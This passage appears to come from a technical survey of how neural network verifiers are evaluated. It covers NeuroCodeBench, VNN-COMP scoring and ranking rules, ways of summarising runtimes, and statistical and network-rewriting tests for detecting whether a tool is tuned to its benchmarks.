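From the first input to the second, the rounded denominator rises by a larger percentage than the numerator, so the output falls. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the program would still violate that property.

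The alternative is to analyse the code itself with a general software verifier, which takes the rounding rules into account. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test this approach. It contains 912 examples in C, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each file includes everything a tool needs, including the code and the property.

The correct answer is known for every example. For a function with a single 32-bit input, a program can find the answer by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion values. An image classifier has too many possible inputs for this. Other examples, including 96 based on SAT ReLU networks, have answers that are known from how the researchers constructed them.

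Eight software verifiers, run with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024, gave a correct answer on an average of 11% of the examples and an incorrect one on 3%. That is about 100 correct and 27 incorrect answers per tool, so roughly one in five definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Some of the difficulty could have come from the mathematical functions that C programs take from a standard library, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The exact results of these functions depend on the library, so a verifier may have no accurate model of their behavior. Manino and colleagues therefore added the functions' complete code to the examples, but this brought only minor improvements.

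Software verifiers are thus not yet a practical replacement for neural network verifiers, but their developers do respond to the benchmark. Most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of NeuroCodeBench was released, while version 2.0 has so far had a more moderate effect. One tool, ESBMC, has not improved steadily since 2018, so its newer versions are not always better on neural network code. SV-COMP has included NeuroCodeBench 2.0 in its official benchmark set since 2026, so developers can check each year whether an update has introduced new errors.

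## Combining many results into a score

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 instances, or up to 43,849 outcomes. Papers and competitions condense such results into a few numbers. The choice of summary can decide which tool ranks first, even if every measured runtime is accurate and every answer is correct.

### Four summaries of the same runs

The following invented example has three tools, ten instances and a time limit of 100 seconds. The entries are running times in seconds, and a dash means a timeout.

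| Instance | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | – | 20 |
| 6 | 50 | – | 30 |
| 7 | 60 | – | 40 |
| 8 | 70 | – | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | – | – |
| 10 | – | 3 | – |

Each tool comes first under at least one common summary.

| Summary | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 9 | 5 | 8 | A |
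| Mean time over the instances that the tool solved | 51.1 s | 3.0 s | 19.8 s | B |
| Mean time over the four instances that all tools solved | 35.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | C |
| Mean time with each timeout counted as 200 s | 66.0 s | 101.5 s | 55.8 s | C |

The number of solved instances doesn't measure speed, and it depends on the time limit. With a limit of 65 seconds, A would no longer solve instances 8 and 9, and C would win by 8 to 7.

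Averaging a tool's runtime over only the instances it solved favors tools that fail on hard instances. If C's developers improved it so that it also solved instance 9, in 95 seconds, its mean would rise from 19.8 to 28.1 seconds, making the improved version look slower.

Restricting the mean to instances that every tool solved makes the comparison fair, but leaves only the instances that the weakest tool can handle. Without B, A and C have eight solved instances in common, and C is 2.3 times as fast as A. Including B leaves only four, on which C is 17.5 times as fast. Adding a weak third tool could therefore exaggerate a speed-up.

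The penalised average in the last row uses all ten instances. If a tool leaves u of n instances unsolved, the limit is L and the penalty factor is k, it is

(total time on solved instances + k × L × u) / n.

With k = 2, this measure is often called PAR2. The factor is a matter of convention, and it can change the order.

| Penalty factor | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 s | 51.5 s | 35.8 s | C, B, A |
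| 2 | 66.0 s | 101.5 s | 55.8 s | C, A, B |
| 10 | 146.0 s | 501.5 s | 215.8 s | A, C, B |

A penalty factor of 1, which Swisa and Katz used for their splitting rule, counts each timeout as the time limit, as if the run had been just about to finish. This gives the lowest average consistent with the timeouts. A higher factor reflects how much a user minds an unsolved instance. Runs that end early with "unknown" or a crash need the same penalty as timeouts, because otherwise a tool could improve its average by giving up quickly.

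A median needs no penalty factor as long as the tool solves more than half of the instances, and a few slow runs barely affect it. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances in the list that Ladner and colleagues published, nnenum averaged about 11 seconds and NeuralSAT about 12, but their medians were 5.0 and 11.5 seconds. Two slow runs, of 77.5 and 61.5 seconds, account for more than a quarter of nnenum's total time. The median describes a typical run better, but the mean is more useful to someone who has to run all 45 instances.

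### Drawing and reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows how many instances each tool solves as the time limit grows. Each tool's curve plots its running times on the instances it solved, sorted from shortest to longest, with k on the horizontal axis and the k-th shortest time on the vertical axis. The example gives the following points.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
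| Tool A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Tool B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | | | | |
| Tool C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | |

The number of instances a tool solves within a time limit is how far right its curve gets before rising above that height. At 10 seconds, B leads with five instances, ahead of C with four and A with none. At 65 seconds, C leads with eight, and at 100 seconds, A leads with nine. When curves cross, the best tool depends on the time limit. The time axis is usually logarithmic, because otherwise all the short times would lie flat along the bottom. Some papers swap the axes, so the labels are worth checking first.

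The plot does not show which instances each tool solved, so readers cannot see from it that A and B together solve all ten instances while A and C together solve only nine. The fifth point is instance 5 for A and C but instance 10 for B, so the vertical distance between two curves is not a speed-up on any particular instance. A scatter plot has one point per instance, with one tool's time on each axis and timeouts along the edges, so it shows which instances each tool solved, but it can compare only two tools at a time.

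The plot can also hide wrong answers. If it includes only correct answers, a tool with 100 wrong answers has the same curve as one with 100 timeouts instead. If it also includes wrong answers, an unsound tool may appear to be the best.

Ladner and colleagues drew a cactus plot for each benchmark, as well as plots that combine benchmarks. A combined plot counts every instance equally, so safeNLP, which has 1,080 of the 3,618 instances in both tracks, strongly influences its shape.

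### Points and penalties in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, either a proof or a counterexample, and subtracts 150 for an incorrect one. A timeout, an error or "unknown" scores 0. One mistake therefore cancels 15 correct answers. On 100 instances, a tool with 95 correct answers and one wrong one scores 950 − 150 = 800 points, the same as a tool with 80 correct answers and no mistakes. In 2021 and 2022, the penalty was 100 points, so the first tool would have scored 850.

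A developer can use these numbers to decide whether a tool should report an uncertain answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, reporting it gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 15/16, or 93.75%.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool earned on it, and multiply by 100.

| Tool | Correct | Penalised | Points | Score |
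|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 1,080 | 0 | 10,800 | 100 |
| Bright | 937 | 0 | 9,370 | 86.8 |
| N2v | 805 | 0 | 8,050 | 74.5 |
| SobolBox | 203 | 0 | 2,030 | 18.8 |
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 |
| Agate | 162 | 661 | −97,530 | 0 |

NeuralSAT solved more instances than Bright but scored nothing on this benchmark because 86 of its answers were penalised. Those answers were probably real counterexamples with a rounding problem. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those instances, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark, and its overall score would have risen from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7. That is 1.1 more than PyRAT's score, so NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

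### Why a score cannot fall below zero

The organisers change any negative benchmark total to 0 before adding up the benchmark scores. NeuralSAT had negative totals on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, and its published overall score matches the sum of its other 20 benchmark scores. Agate had 955 incorrect results and no positive total on any benchmark, so its overall score was 0.

This rule limits the damage from a single bug. Without it, Agate would have lost 903 points on safeNLP alone. But once a tool's total on a benchmark is negative, further mistakes there don't lower its overall score. If negative scores had counted in full, two pairs of adjacent tools would have swapped ranks in 2026.

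| Tool | Published score | Score with negative totals included |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 520.3 |
| Act | 650.3 | 594.7 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 389.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 395.8 |

The rule can even reward guessing. A program that printed "unsat" for every instance would score 100 on each of the four benchmarks where no tool found a counterexample, about 73 on LinearizeNN and about 4 on MetaRoom. Its total on each of the other 18 benchmarks would be negative and would count as 0. Its overall score would be about 477, enough for 12th place, ahead of SobolBox and Agate. A low overall score in VNN-COMP is therefore not evidence that a tool can verify anything, and readers should check where its points come from.

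### Equal weights and the 2026 ranking

The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the maximum for the 24 regular benchmarks is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Benchmarks with a positive score | Instances solved | Place by instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 24 | 3,108 | 2 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 2,679 | 3 |
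| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 20 | 2,637 | 4 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 19 | 1,991 | 6 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 13 | 1,776 | 7 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 8 | N2v | 984.5 | 20 | 1,677 | 8 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 15 | 1,551 | 10 |
| 10 | Act | 650.3 | 10 | 1,558 | 9 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 11 | 1,378 | 11 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 10 | 559 | 12 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 13 |

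Every benchmark has the same weight, so an instance in a small benchmark is worth much more than one in a large benchmark. Solving one of the 12 instances in Cersyve, which concerns safety certificates for control systems, is worth 8.3 points, 90 times as much as solving one in safeNLP. Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but placed below both. Of its 2,048 solved instances, 937 came from safeNLP and earned 86.8 points, while NNV earned 55 points with 11 counterexamples on cGAN.

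Bright also entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks, so it received no points on the other 13. Counting only the benchmarks where each tool scored, Bright averaged 91 points over 11 benchmarks, CORA 81 over 13, and NNV 61 over 19. A user whose networks resemble those in Bright's 11 benchmarks might reasonably prefer it. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support all benchmarks. They consider this a valuable incentive to write tools that people can easily apply to new problems, but they worry that it discourages new teams.

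Counting instances would also be biased, since safeNLP makes up almost a third of the regular track. The first four places are the same under either method, but the size of α,β-CROWN's lead depends on the weights. Of the 65.4 points that separate it from Vibecheck, 38.9 come from 14 additional counterexamples on the traffic-sign benchmark.

The Model Checking Contest (MCC), in which tools analyse models of concurrent systems, uses a compromise between the two methods. It keeps each model's contribution to a category between 102 and 221 points, so a model with many instances can count for more than one with few, but only about twice as much.

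Because scores are scaled by the best result, a tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. On ViT, α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points for 123 proofs because Act was credited with 200. Without Act, the same proofs would have earned it 100 points.

An extra entrant can reverse the order of two other tools. Suppose again that NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on its 86 penalised safeNLP instances and finished 1.1 points ahead of PyRAT. If Act had also withdrawn, PyRAT would have gained 21.9 points on ViT and NeuralSAT only 19.7, putting PyRAT back in front. For the same reason, scores from different years are not comparable, even on an unchanged benchmark. The number of instances a tool solves does not depend on which other tools enter.

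### The former time bonus

Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe a bonus of 2 points for the fastest tool on each solved instance and 1 point for the second fastest. The 2021 edition had the same bonus. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, nnenum was the fastest tool on one ACAS Xu instance, with a time of 7.4 seconds (6.4 after subtracting startup overhead), and received 12 points. Venus was second fastest and received 11, while α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL solved the instance more slowly and received 10 each.

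With the bonus, a tool could outscore a rival that solved considerably more instances. A tool that solved 100 instances and was fastest on all of them would receive 1,200 points, while one that solved 115 but was never among the two fastest would receive 1,150. In 2021, violated instances on which a simple attack succeeded were worth only 1 point each, so the bonus for being fastest on them was twice the score for the answer itself.

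The 2025 rules, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, no longer include a time bonus, and neither do the 2026 rules. Neither set gives a reason, but a likely one is the correction for startup overhead, which Brix and colleagues had already criticised as flawed and noisy.

Without a bonus, large differences in speed no longer affect the score. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum needed 1.1 seconds and SobolBox 66.3, and both received 10 points. The published tables still have a column called "Fastest", but it contains only zeros, which don't reflect the tools' speed.

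Developers also have less reason to make a tool faster once it finishes within the limit. They can let it try one method after another until the time runs out, because an answer just before the limit earns full points and a timeout loses none. Brix and colleagues point out that a practical user would rather have a tool that recognises instances it cannot solve and stops early. They suggest a single time limit for a whole benchmark, so that a tool could use time saved on one instance for the others.

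### How other competitions present their results

SV-COMP, the competition for programs that verify ordinary software, weights proofs and violations differently. One category has 314 correct programs, 113 incorrect ones and a maximum of 741 points, which fits 2 points for a proof and 1 for a violation. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for either. On safeNLP, CORA had 258 proofs and 639 counterexamples, and NNV had 254 and 645. NNV solved more instances, 899 to 897, but CORA would lead by 1,155 to 1,153 if proofs counted double.

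SV-COMP also publishes separate rankings for proofs and violations. In 2026, UAutomizer won the overall ranking for C programs and the proof ranking, while Symbiotic won the violation ranking. Separate rankings would be informative for neural network verifiers too. In VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT was third by number of proofs and seventh by number of counterexamples, while N2v was tenth and fourth, respectively.

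SV-COMP reports negative totals. In its reachability category, the tool Infer has −131,447 points, while the maximum is 23,331. The organisers also list the total processor time of the successful runs, which has the same weakness as a mean over solved instances. Crux used 8,000 seconds and earned 2,821 points, while CPAchecker used 550,000 seconds and earned 12,866.

SV-COMP's score-based quantile plots improve on the cactus plot by including wrong answers. A tool's curve starts at the sum of its penalties, moves right by the points for each correct answer, from fastest to slowest, and ends at the tool's total score. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, nnenum's curve for safeNLP would start at −8,100 and end at 310. An ordinary cactus plot would show only nnenum's 841 correct answers, making it look better than N2v, which had 805 correct answers and no penalties.

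ARCH-COMP publishes tables of results without scoring or ranking the tools. Under VNN-COMP's scoring rules, CORA would get full credit for its CartPole proof even though it used a reduced initial set, and immrax would lose 150 points for its single-pendulum counterexample even though it applies to a modified problem. A points system makes sense only after the organisers have made sure that every tool is run on the same problem.

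### The minimum for a results table

Suppose instances 1 and 2 of the ten invented ones are violated and the other eight hold. A sufficient table would then look like this.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Counterexample found and checked | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeouts | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Other runs without an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved by no other tool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
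| Penalised average (factor 2, limit 100 s) | 66.0 s | 101.5 s | 55.8 s |

The first five rows add up to the number of instances, so readers can see that none are missing. Wrong answers need their own row even when the count is zero. Solvers disagreed in the 2025 edition of CHC-COMP, a competition for tools that solve a type of logic formula common in program verification, and participants later received a request for tables to at least mark wrong results. The row for instances that no other tool solved shows unique contributions, which the averages hide. C has the best penalised average, but someone who already has A would gain no answers from C, while B would add an answer for instance 10.

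A paper with several benchmarks needs one such table for each, because a total across benchmarks would depend on their sizes. If the paper also gives an overall score, it should include the formula and say whether the ranking changes when every instance counts equally. Each table's caption should state the time limit, the machine and whether the times include startup overhead.

Authors should publish the result and running time for every instance. Readers can then calculate any other summary, including the number of instances each tool would have solved with a shorter time limit. They cannot calculate that number for a longer limit, so authors who are unsure which limit their readers care about should choose the longest their computing resources allow.

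## Testing whether a method is tuned to the benchmark

J. N. Hooker argued in *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong* (1995) that a race between algorithms shows which one is faster but not why. He also warned that a standard set of test problems can influence which algorithms a whole field develops. If researchers judge every new algorithm on the same problems, one that does well on other problems looks like a failure and may never be published. The published algorithms are then the ones that suit the standard problems, even if nobody meant to favour them.

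Hooker was writing about optimisation, but developers of neural network verifiers are in a similar position. They have tested their tools on the 45 ACAS Xu networks since 2017 and on the current CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks since 2022. Results on these networks are enough to show that a verifier is fast on them, but a claim that its method is better in general also needs evidence from networks its developers did not use while working on it.

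### How a verifier comes to fit a benchmark

The most visible way to tune a verifier to a benchmark is to choose its settings for that benchmark, such as how many subproblems to process at once or how long to spend improving a bound before splitting. A developer can try different values on the benchmark and keep the fastest, but part of the apparent gain may be luck. Suppose 250 combinations of settings are equally fast on average, but their running times on any single network vary with a standard deviation of 10%. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 250 will look about 28% faster than average on the network used to choose it. On the next network, it will on average be no faster than the others. In practice, similar settings give similar times, so the effect is usually smaller.

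Design choices can have the same effect without leaving any setting to inspect. A developer might try a new splitting rule, see that it solves three more ACAS Xu instances, and keep it. The developer might then delete another rule because it solves none of those three, although it might have helped on image classifiers. After several years of such decisions, even a tool with no adjustable settings can fit the benchmark closely.

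A tool's code can also contain special cases for certain benchmarks. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox's developer describes a separate search mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs. This is reasonable because a user's network might have binary inputs too. But a program that recognised a file by its name and printed a stored answer would be useless outside the benchmark. VNN-COMP's scripts pass the benchmark's name to the tool along with the network and property files, so a tool can load settings for that benchmark without examining the network.

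Selective publication can make a method look better than it is even if no one tunes it to the benchmark. If 20 teams each test an idea with no real benefit, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing improvement, the chance that at least one team sees one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That team may publish an honest paper while the others publish nothing. The same happens on a smaller scale when one team tests ten benchmarks and reports the best four.

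### A grid search on one ACAS Xu network

Few papers describe their tuning as openly as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its method bounds the probability that a network's outputs meet the property being verified when random noise affects the inputs. The method cuts the input region into boxes and uses CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes contain 92% of the probability and the unsafe ones 3%, the probability of safety lies between 92% and 97%. The undecided boxes contain the other 5%, which is the width of the interval, and a narrower interval is a better result.

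Li and colleagues tried all 250 combinations of the method's settings: five ways of sampling points, two depths for the decision tree built from them, and 25 rules for where the tree cuts the region. They ran this search on the ACAS Xu network N₁,₆ with property 2, then used the best combination on nine networks, including N₁,₆. The table compares the widths of their intervals with those of ProbStar, an earlier tool.

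| Network | Li and colleagues | ProbStar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ (used for tuning) | 0.015 | 0.063 | 4.2 |
| N₂,₂ | 0.068 | 0.088 | 1.3 |
| N₂,₉ | 0.046 | 0.120 | 2.6 |
| N₃,₁ | 0.049 | 0.056 | 1.1 |
| N₃,₆ | 0.067 | 0.100 | 1.5 |
| N₃,₇ | 0.076 | 0.086 | 1.1 |
| N₄,₁ | 0.038 | 0.084 | 2.2 |
| N₄,₇ | 0.066 | 0.101 | 1.5 |
| N₅,₃ | 0.027 | 0.046 | 1.7 |

The new method's advantage is largest on N₁,₆, the network used for tuning, and the running times follow the same pattern. With parallel computing, the new method was 6.8 times as fast as ProbStar on N₁,₆ and 1.1 to 3.0 times as fast on the other networks, though it used a graphics card and ProbStar did not.

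Another possible explanation is that N₁,₆ is an easy network. It was the third easiest of the nine for ProbStar by both width and time. Li and colleagues also tuned their method for a rocket-landing controller, on one of four combinations of network and property. The ratio was 2.4 on that combination and 1.1, 3.2 and 4.5 on the other three. The settings from N₁,₆ also worked on networks with a different activation function, tanh, that the team had trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. Among these networks, the largest gains over a basic branch-and-bound method were on the copies of N₅,₃ and N₄,₇.

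The settings found by the search only decide where to cut. CROWN still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so bad settings give an interval that is wide but still correct. The method's lead over ProbStar also holds on the eight networks not used in the search.

The size of that lead is less certain. The geometric mean of the nine ratios is 1.75, but it falls to 1.57 without N₁,₆, and the lower figure is the better estimate for a new network of this kind. Li and colleagues describe a search for settings only for their own method and ran ProbStar with its default parallel setting, so some of the difference may come from unequal tuning. The search on the rocket controller led to different settings. A user with a third kind of network would therefore have to choose between the two combinations of settings or run another search, and the published running times exclude search time.

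Repeating the search on another network, such as N₃,₇, would help show whether the pattern comes from tuning or from N₁,₆ itself. If the ratio on N₃,₇ rose well above 1.1 and the ratio on N₁,₆ fell, tuning would explain much of the pattern. If the ratio on N₁,₆ were still higher, the network would be the more likely cause.

It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues tested the original property 2. They write that it forbids the network from choosing "clear of conflict", but the original only forbids giving that advisory the highest, and therefore worst, score. The published code is worth checking before comparing results.

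### How much settings matter

In 2022, König, Hoos and van Rijn used an automatic search to choose settings for the optimisation solver inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Both then needed much less processor time on average, although their verification methods had not changed. A paper that compares a tuned new tool with an old one on its default settings could therefore report a large speed-up even if the new method contributed nothing.

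VNN-COMP reduces this imbalance by letting every team choose its own settings. In the 2026 report, several teams mention how they adapted their tools.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Developers' account |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | separate version for the competition; external solver for certain benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | no tuning |
| NNV | 5 | method chosen according to the benchmark |
| SobolBox | 12 | separate mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs |
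| Agate | 13 | smaller batches for large networks |

NNV's developers tailor their approach to each benchmark, starting with either an exact method or one of several approximate ones, depending on the benchmark's complexity. A user with a new network has to work out which benchmark it resembles most. PyRAT's rule of splitting the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones is easier to transfer, because a program can apply it to any network based on its size.

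NeuralSAT's developers say it works on all the benchmarks without tuning. According to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, it came fourth in its first VNN-COMP, in 2023, and second in 2024. If the developers are right, a tool can do well in the competition without separate settings for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's design may still reflect years of testing on the same networks.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly because leading verifiers are difficult to configure, and it is meant to show what a non-expert can achieve. It uses the same library as α,β-CROWN to compute bounds, but solved about half as many instances in the regular track. The totals do not show how much of that difference came from better splitting and how much from better settings. The organisers ran each tool as its team had configured it, so there is no comparable run of α,β-CROWN with its default settings. Anyone can compare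 the α,β-CROWN team's competition repository with the main version to see which settings differ, and run both to measure the effect.

### What random seeds protect against

VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers to include a program that generates their instances from a random seed, a number that determines all the random choices. If the organisers pick a new seed after the teams submit their tools, they can draw held-out instances, which the developers did not see while building and tuning the tools. Stored answers and settings that help only with particular images then give no advantage.

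A new seed changes some benchmarks much more than others.

| Benchmark | What a new seed can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | nothing | 45 networks and 10 properties |
| Aircraft maintenance (Collins RUL CNN) | the data points around which some properties apply | 3 networks |
| Traffic signs | the three images for each network | 3 networks and 5 perturbation sizes |
| VGGNet16 | the images and the pixels that may change | 1 network |
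| safeNLP | which 1,080 input regions the benchmark includes | the networks |

The networks stay the same in all five cases, so changing the seed tests whether a method generalises to new images but not to new networks. A setting that suits the weights of VGGNet16, for example, will suit them for any image, even if it would not work on another network. Seeds are therefore a more limited safeguard against tuning than their use suggests.

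This limitation affects about two thirds of the instances in the regular track. Twelve of the track's 24 benchmarks have three networks or fewer. According to the statistics that Ladner and colleagues publish, these twelve contain 2,239 of the 3,373 instances but only 21 networks. There may be 22 networks, because the statistics list one for safeNLP while its proposers describe two. The teams could download all of these networks before the deadline.

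Even the networks in a new benchmark are not held out. In 2026, teams had at least a couple of weeks after benchmark proposals closed before their tools were due. Some preparation is necessary, since a tool may not yet support a new type of layer, but teams can also use this time to tune their tools to the benchmark.

The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions but do not propose a specific rule. One option would be to stop passing the benchmark's name to the tools. A tool could still choose its settings based on the number of inputs or the types of layers, which any user's network also provides. Requiring a single configuration for all benchmarks would be stricter, but it would penalise sensible choices such as smaller batches for large networks.

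### Vibecheck and the public benchmarks

In its first year, Vibecheck scored less than 3% below the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of the code. They used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Most of Vibecheck's techniques already existed in other verifiers, but the developers describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards as "maybe new".

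One might expect a team that builds a strong verifier in two months to rely heavily on public benchmarks. In their description for the competition report, Wehbe and Bak do not say which instances they used to test intermediate versions. Testing on the public benchmarks would have been normal, since the organisers publish them partly for that purpose. Bak published a longer account of the development process, *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding*, in July 2026.

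Programming assistants make it easier to try many versions of a tool. If a programmer can test five variants a week and an assistant can test fifty, the best of the fifty is more likely to owe part of its result to luck on the test instances. Held-out networks are therefore more useful for any tool developed this way, but the use of an assistant is not evidence that Vibecheck is overfitted.

The competition results also don't establish whether Vibecheck is tuned to the benchmarks. It narrowly beat α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet, whose network has been public since 2022, but did worse on certified training and isomorphic ACAS Xu, which were both new in 2026. Tuning to the older benchmarks could explain this pattern, but so could a less mature splitting method or having had little time to add support for properties that involve two networks. Vibecheck's code is public, so other researchers could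 apply the tests described below.

### Why 186 instances are not 186 independent trials

If a new tool solves 20 more of the 186 ACAS Xu instances than an old one, this is weaker evidence than it would be if the instances were independent, because many of them share a network or a property. If one network's neurons are unusually hard to bound, all the properties checked on that network become harder. Instances with the same property also have the same input region, and a tool may fail on all of them for the same reason. SuperSimple, for example, apparently solved none of the 45 instances of property 1.

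A bootstrap can estimate how much the difference between the tools depends on particular networks. It imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing results. For simplicity, this invented example uses only the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4. The new tool solves all four properties on five networks where the old tool solves none. On the other 40 networks, the two tools solve the same instances.

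1. For each network, write down how many more instances the new tool solves. This gives five 4s and forty 0s.
2. Draw 45 networks at random from this list, putting each one back before the next draw. Some networks will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Add up the numbers for the 45 drawn networks. If the five networks with a 4 appear seven times in total, the sum is 28. If they appear twice, it is 8.
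4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000, and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the sums.

A bootstrap that draws individual instances would give too narrow a range because the gains come in groups of four.

| What the bootstrap draws | Standard deviation | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 180 instances | 4.2 | 12 to 29 |
| 45 networks | 8.4 | 4 to 36 |

Both methods give estimates centred on 20 extra instances, but the range is almost twice as wide when the bootstrap resamples networks. About one bootstrap sample in 200 contains none of the five networks and so shows no gain.

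A common formula for the effective number of independent instances is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of instances, m is the number per network, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same network. In the example, ρ is 1 because the four results on each network are always the same, so the 180 instances are worth only 45. With ρ = 0.3, they would be worth about 95.

Drawing networks can also give a narrower range than drawing instances. If the 20 extra instances were on 20 different networks, the standard deviation would be 3.3, slightly less than when drawing instances. The new tool's gain would then be spread over nearly half of the networks and would depend less on any few of them.

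Even the wider range understates the uncertainty about other problems. The bootstrap keeps the same four properties in every draw, so it cannot show what would happen with a fifth. It also treats the 45 networks as a random sample, although they have the same layers and their developers trained them all to imitate parts of one table. All 200 TinyImageNet instances use the same network, so resampling the images can show how the result would vary with other images, but not with another network.

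Li and colleagues' method gave a narrower interval than ProbStar on all eight networks they had not used for tuning. If the two methods were equally good and the networks independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The networks are related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, and it concerns only property 2.

### Comparing default and tuned settings

The easiest way to test for overfitting is to run the tool with both default and tuned settings, on the familiar benchmark and on a new one. In this invented example, each benchmark has 100 instances, and each entry is the number solved.

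| | Familiar benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, default settings | 60 | 50 |
| New tool, settings tuned on the familiar benchmark | 85 | 52 |
| New tool, settings tuned on the new benchmark | not run | 72 |
| Older tool, default settings | 65 | 58 |

With tuned settings, the new tool leads the older tool by 20 instances on the familiar benchmark but trails it by 6 on the new one. Tuning raised the new tool's result by 25 instances on the familiar benchmark and by 2 on the new one, so almost none of the gain carried over. The third row shows that the tool can do well on the new benchmark, but only after it is retuned. A fair comparison would give the older tool the same number of tuning trials.

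If a tool chooses settings by the benchmark's name, running the benchmark under an invented name shows how the tool behaves when it does not recognise the problem. This takes no extra programming, but the tool may stop with an error.

### Retraining the networks

Tests with default settings cannot detect design choices that fit a particular set of weights, but researchers can check for them by training new networks with the same layers and data but different random starting weights. They can then run the new tool and the one it is compared with on both the original and retrained networks. If the new tool's lead disappears on the retrained networks, the method is probably tuned to the original weights.

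The difference between the tools is more informative than the total number of solved instances, because networks trained for the same task can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In Kaulen's certified-training experiments, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of images for one CIFAR-10 network and on 14.3% for a wider version trained for the same perturbation size. It is therefore better to retrain each network several times than once. Five retrained copies of each of the two CIFAR-100 networks would give ten new networks, enough for a rough bootstrap.

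A retrained network may violate a property that the original satisfies, so authors should report proofs and counterexamples separately for the original and retrained networks. Researchers who lack the original training data can train a new network to imitate the old one's outputs, as Li and colleagues did for their tanh networks. For ACAS Xu, copies with ReLU neurons and the original layer sizes would be closer to the original networks.

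### Rewriting a network without changing its function

A tool may also depend on how a file happens to represent a network. One way to test this is to change the order of the neurons in a layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match. Another is to multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For any z,

ReLU(2z) / 2 = ReLU(z),

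so the network's outputs stay the same. Powers of two are the best choice because a computer can normally multiply and divide by them without rounding.

The small network that Swisa and Katz used to explain splitting shows what such a test can reveal. Its output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier always splits on the neuron whose ReLU input has the widest range. Since 2x₁ ranges from −2 to 2 (width 4) and x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2 to 1 (width 3), the verifier starts with the first neuron, which is the better choice for this network.

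Now double the second neuron's weights and halve its output:

−ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) / 2.

The second sum now ranges from −4 to 2, a width of 6, so the verifier starts with the second neuron and may need an extra split. The function and the interval bounds on its output are unchanged. The splitting rule worked well on the original network only because of how that network's weights happened to be scaled. The rule might look better than it is on a benchmark whose networks all came from the same training program.

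Both kinds of rewriting are quick to apply to a whole benchmark and keep every correct answer the same, apart from rounding when the order of additions changes. They also expose a program that recognises files and prints stored answers. ReluSplitter is less suitable because it deliberately makes networks harder to verify, so even a tool that isn't tuned to the original networks may slow down. A tool that passes the rewriting test may still be tuned to the functions that the networks compute, so the test does not replace retraining.

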